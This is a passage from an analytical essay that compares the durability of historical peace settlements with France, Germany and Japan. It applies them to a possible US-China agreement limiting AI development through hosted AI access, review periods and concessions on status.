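A shared enemy explains West Germany's case well. It explains France's less well, unless we count the revolutionaries and Bonapartists whom both Louis XVIII and the allies feared. Japan and the United States had no common enemy in 1922, and neither did Germany and France in 1925. Stresemann even signed a neutrality treaty with the Soviet Union in 1926. The presence of a shared enemy therefore matches the outcomes only if France's domestic enemies count as well as West Germany's foreign one.

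The presence of foreign troops is another factor that partly matches the outcomes. Troops were stationed in France and West Germany but never in Japan, and they had left the Rhineland before Hitler broke the agreement. However, the allies left France after three years, and the peace held for another 36. Troops may have been useful mainly while a settlement was new, or France may have kept to the settlement for other reasons. Edelstein adds that a long occupation tends to provoke nationalist resistance, so keeping troops in place is not a safe solution in general.

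The settlements with Japan and Germany both failed after domestic upheaval, in Japan between 1930 and 1932 and in Germany in 1933. France had a revolution in 1830 but did not overturn its settlement. The kind of government that takes over seems to matter more than the change of government. This is little help in advance, since negotiators in 1925 could not know who would be in power in 1936. Negotiators can only design a settlement so that any later government would lose by breaking it.

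Status is the hardest explanation to judge, because all four powers received some. France and West Germany regained the rank they wanted, though West Germany had to do without nuclear weapons. Germany's seat on the League Council in 1926 was an honour, but Hitler gave it up in 1933. Japan already had such a seat, but the naval treaty set out its lower rank in an easily quoted ratio. Granting status therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a settlement last. An agreement that visibly ranks one country below another may give its opponents in the lower-ranked country something to campaign against.

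Comparing settlements with the same country gives slightly better evidence, because more stays constant. France got a generous peace without an occupation in 1814, which failed within a year. The 1815 peace was harsher, with guarantees and a way to earn relief, and it lasted. Germany had a guarantee without troops behind it after 1930, and one with troops after 1955. Both pairs suggest that somebody has to be able to enforce the terms early on. But Napoleon's escape in 1815 was partly luck, and the Germany of 1955 was divided and had suffered a far greater defeat than in 1918.

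Four cases chosen because they are famous cannot establish a general rule. If twenty features of these settlements were each present or absent by independent coin tosses, any one feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes, and the chance that at least one did so would be about 72 percent. An explanation may therefore fit all four cases by chance. The cases also differ, since Japan was a wartime ally when it signed and the other three had recently lost a war. They are more useful for showing how particular clauses worked than for predicting which agreements will last.

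### What a hosted AI service could reproduce

An AI agreement could easily copy some of these features. It could include a review after three years, as in the French treaty, at which good conduct brings better access or looser limits. It could state its limits as common rules for several countries, as the 1954 ceilings did, so that the lagging state is not alone in accepting them. A hosted service would also give the leading state some of the leverage of an occupying army without the resentment foreign soldiers cause, because the leading state could reduce the service in small steps and restore it quickly.

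Hosted access could not give the lagging state a final settlement. France knew that the last allied soldier would leave within five years whatever happened, and West Germany regained its sovereignty. A state that relies on hosted access remains dependent for as long as the agreement lasts, and its position weakens if it has stopped building AI. A leader could offer an end point, such as a date when the limit on AI development expires, but it would then lose what it had bargained for.

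The leader also risks little by hosting, because a provider that switches off a model in its own data centre loses little more than a customer. British soldiers in Germany, by contrast, would have been in the path of a Soviet attack, which made Britain's promise to fight more believable. The freeze on Pacific bases left the American fleet less able to attack Japan. To match these guarantees, the leader would have to add something separate from the service, such as a deposit of chips abroad or a limit on its own military AI.

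The agreement would also need a separate concession on status. Giving China a seat on the body that sets the limits and judges breaches would be closer to what France received in 1818 than giving it user accounts, however many. The United States would have to accept Chinese votes on rules that bind American companies, and nothing in its current policy suggests that it would.

The four settlements covered territory, money, warships, troops and weapons. None restricted a general technology, as an AI development limit would. The victors of 1945 at first intended to limit German and Japanese industry, which is a closer comparison, but according to Edelstein the United States reversed that policy once the Cold War began and it needed both countries to be strong.

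A shared enemy is the hardest feature for an agreement to create. Dangerous AI might serve as one, and Bessent's agenda for the talks with China already covers some of its dangers. But American and Chinese officials would have to agree that an AI accident threatens them more than the other country's AI does, whereas West Germans and Americans agreed about where the Soviet army was and what it might do.
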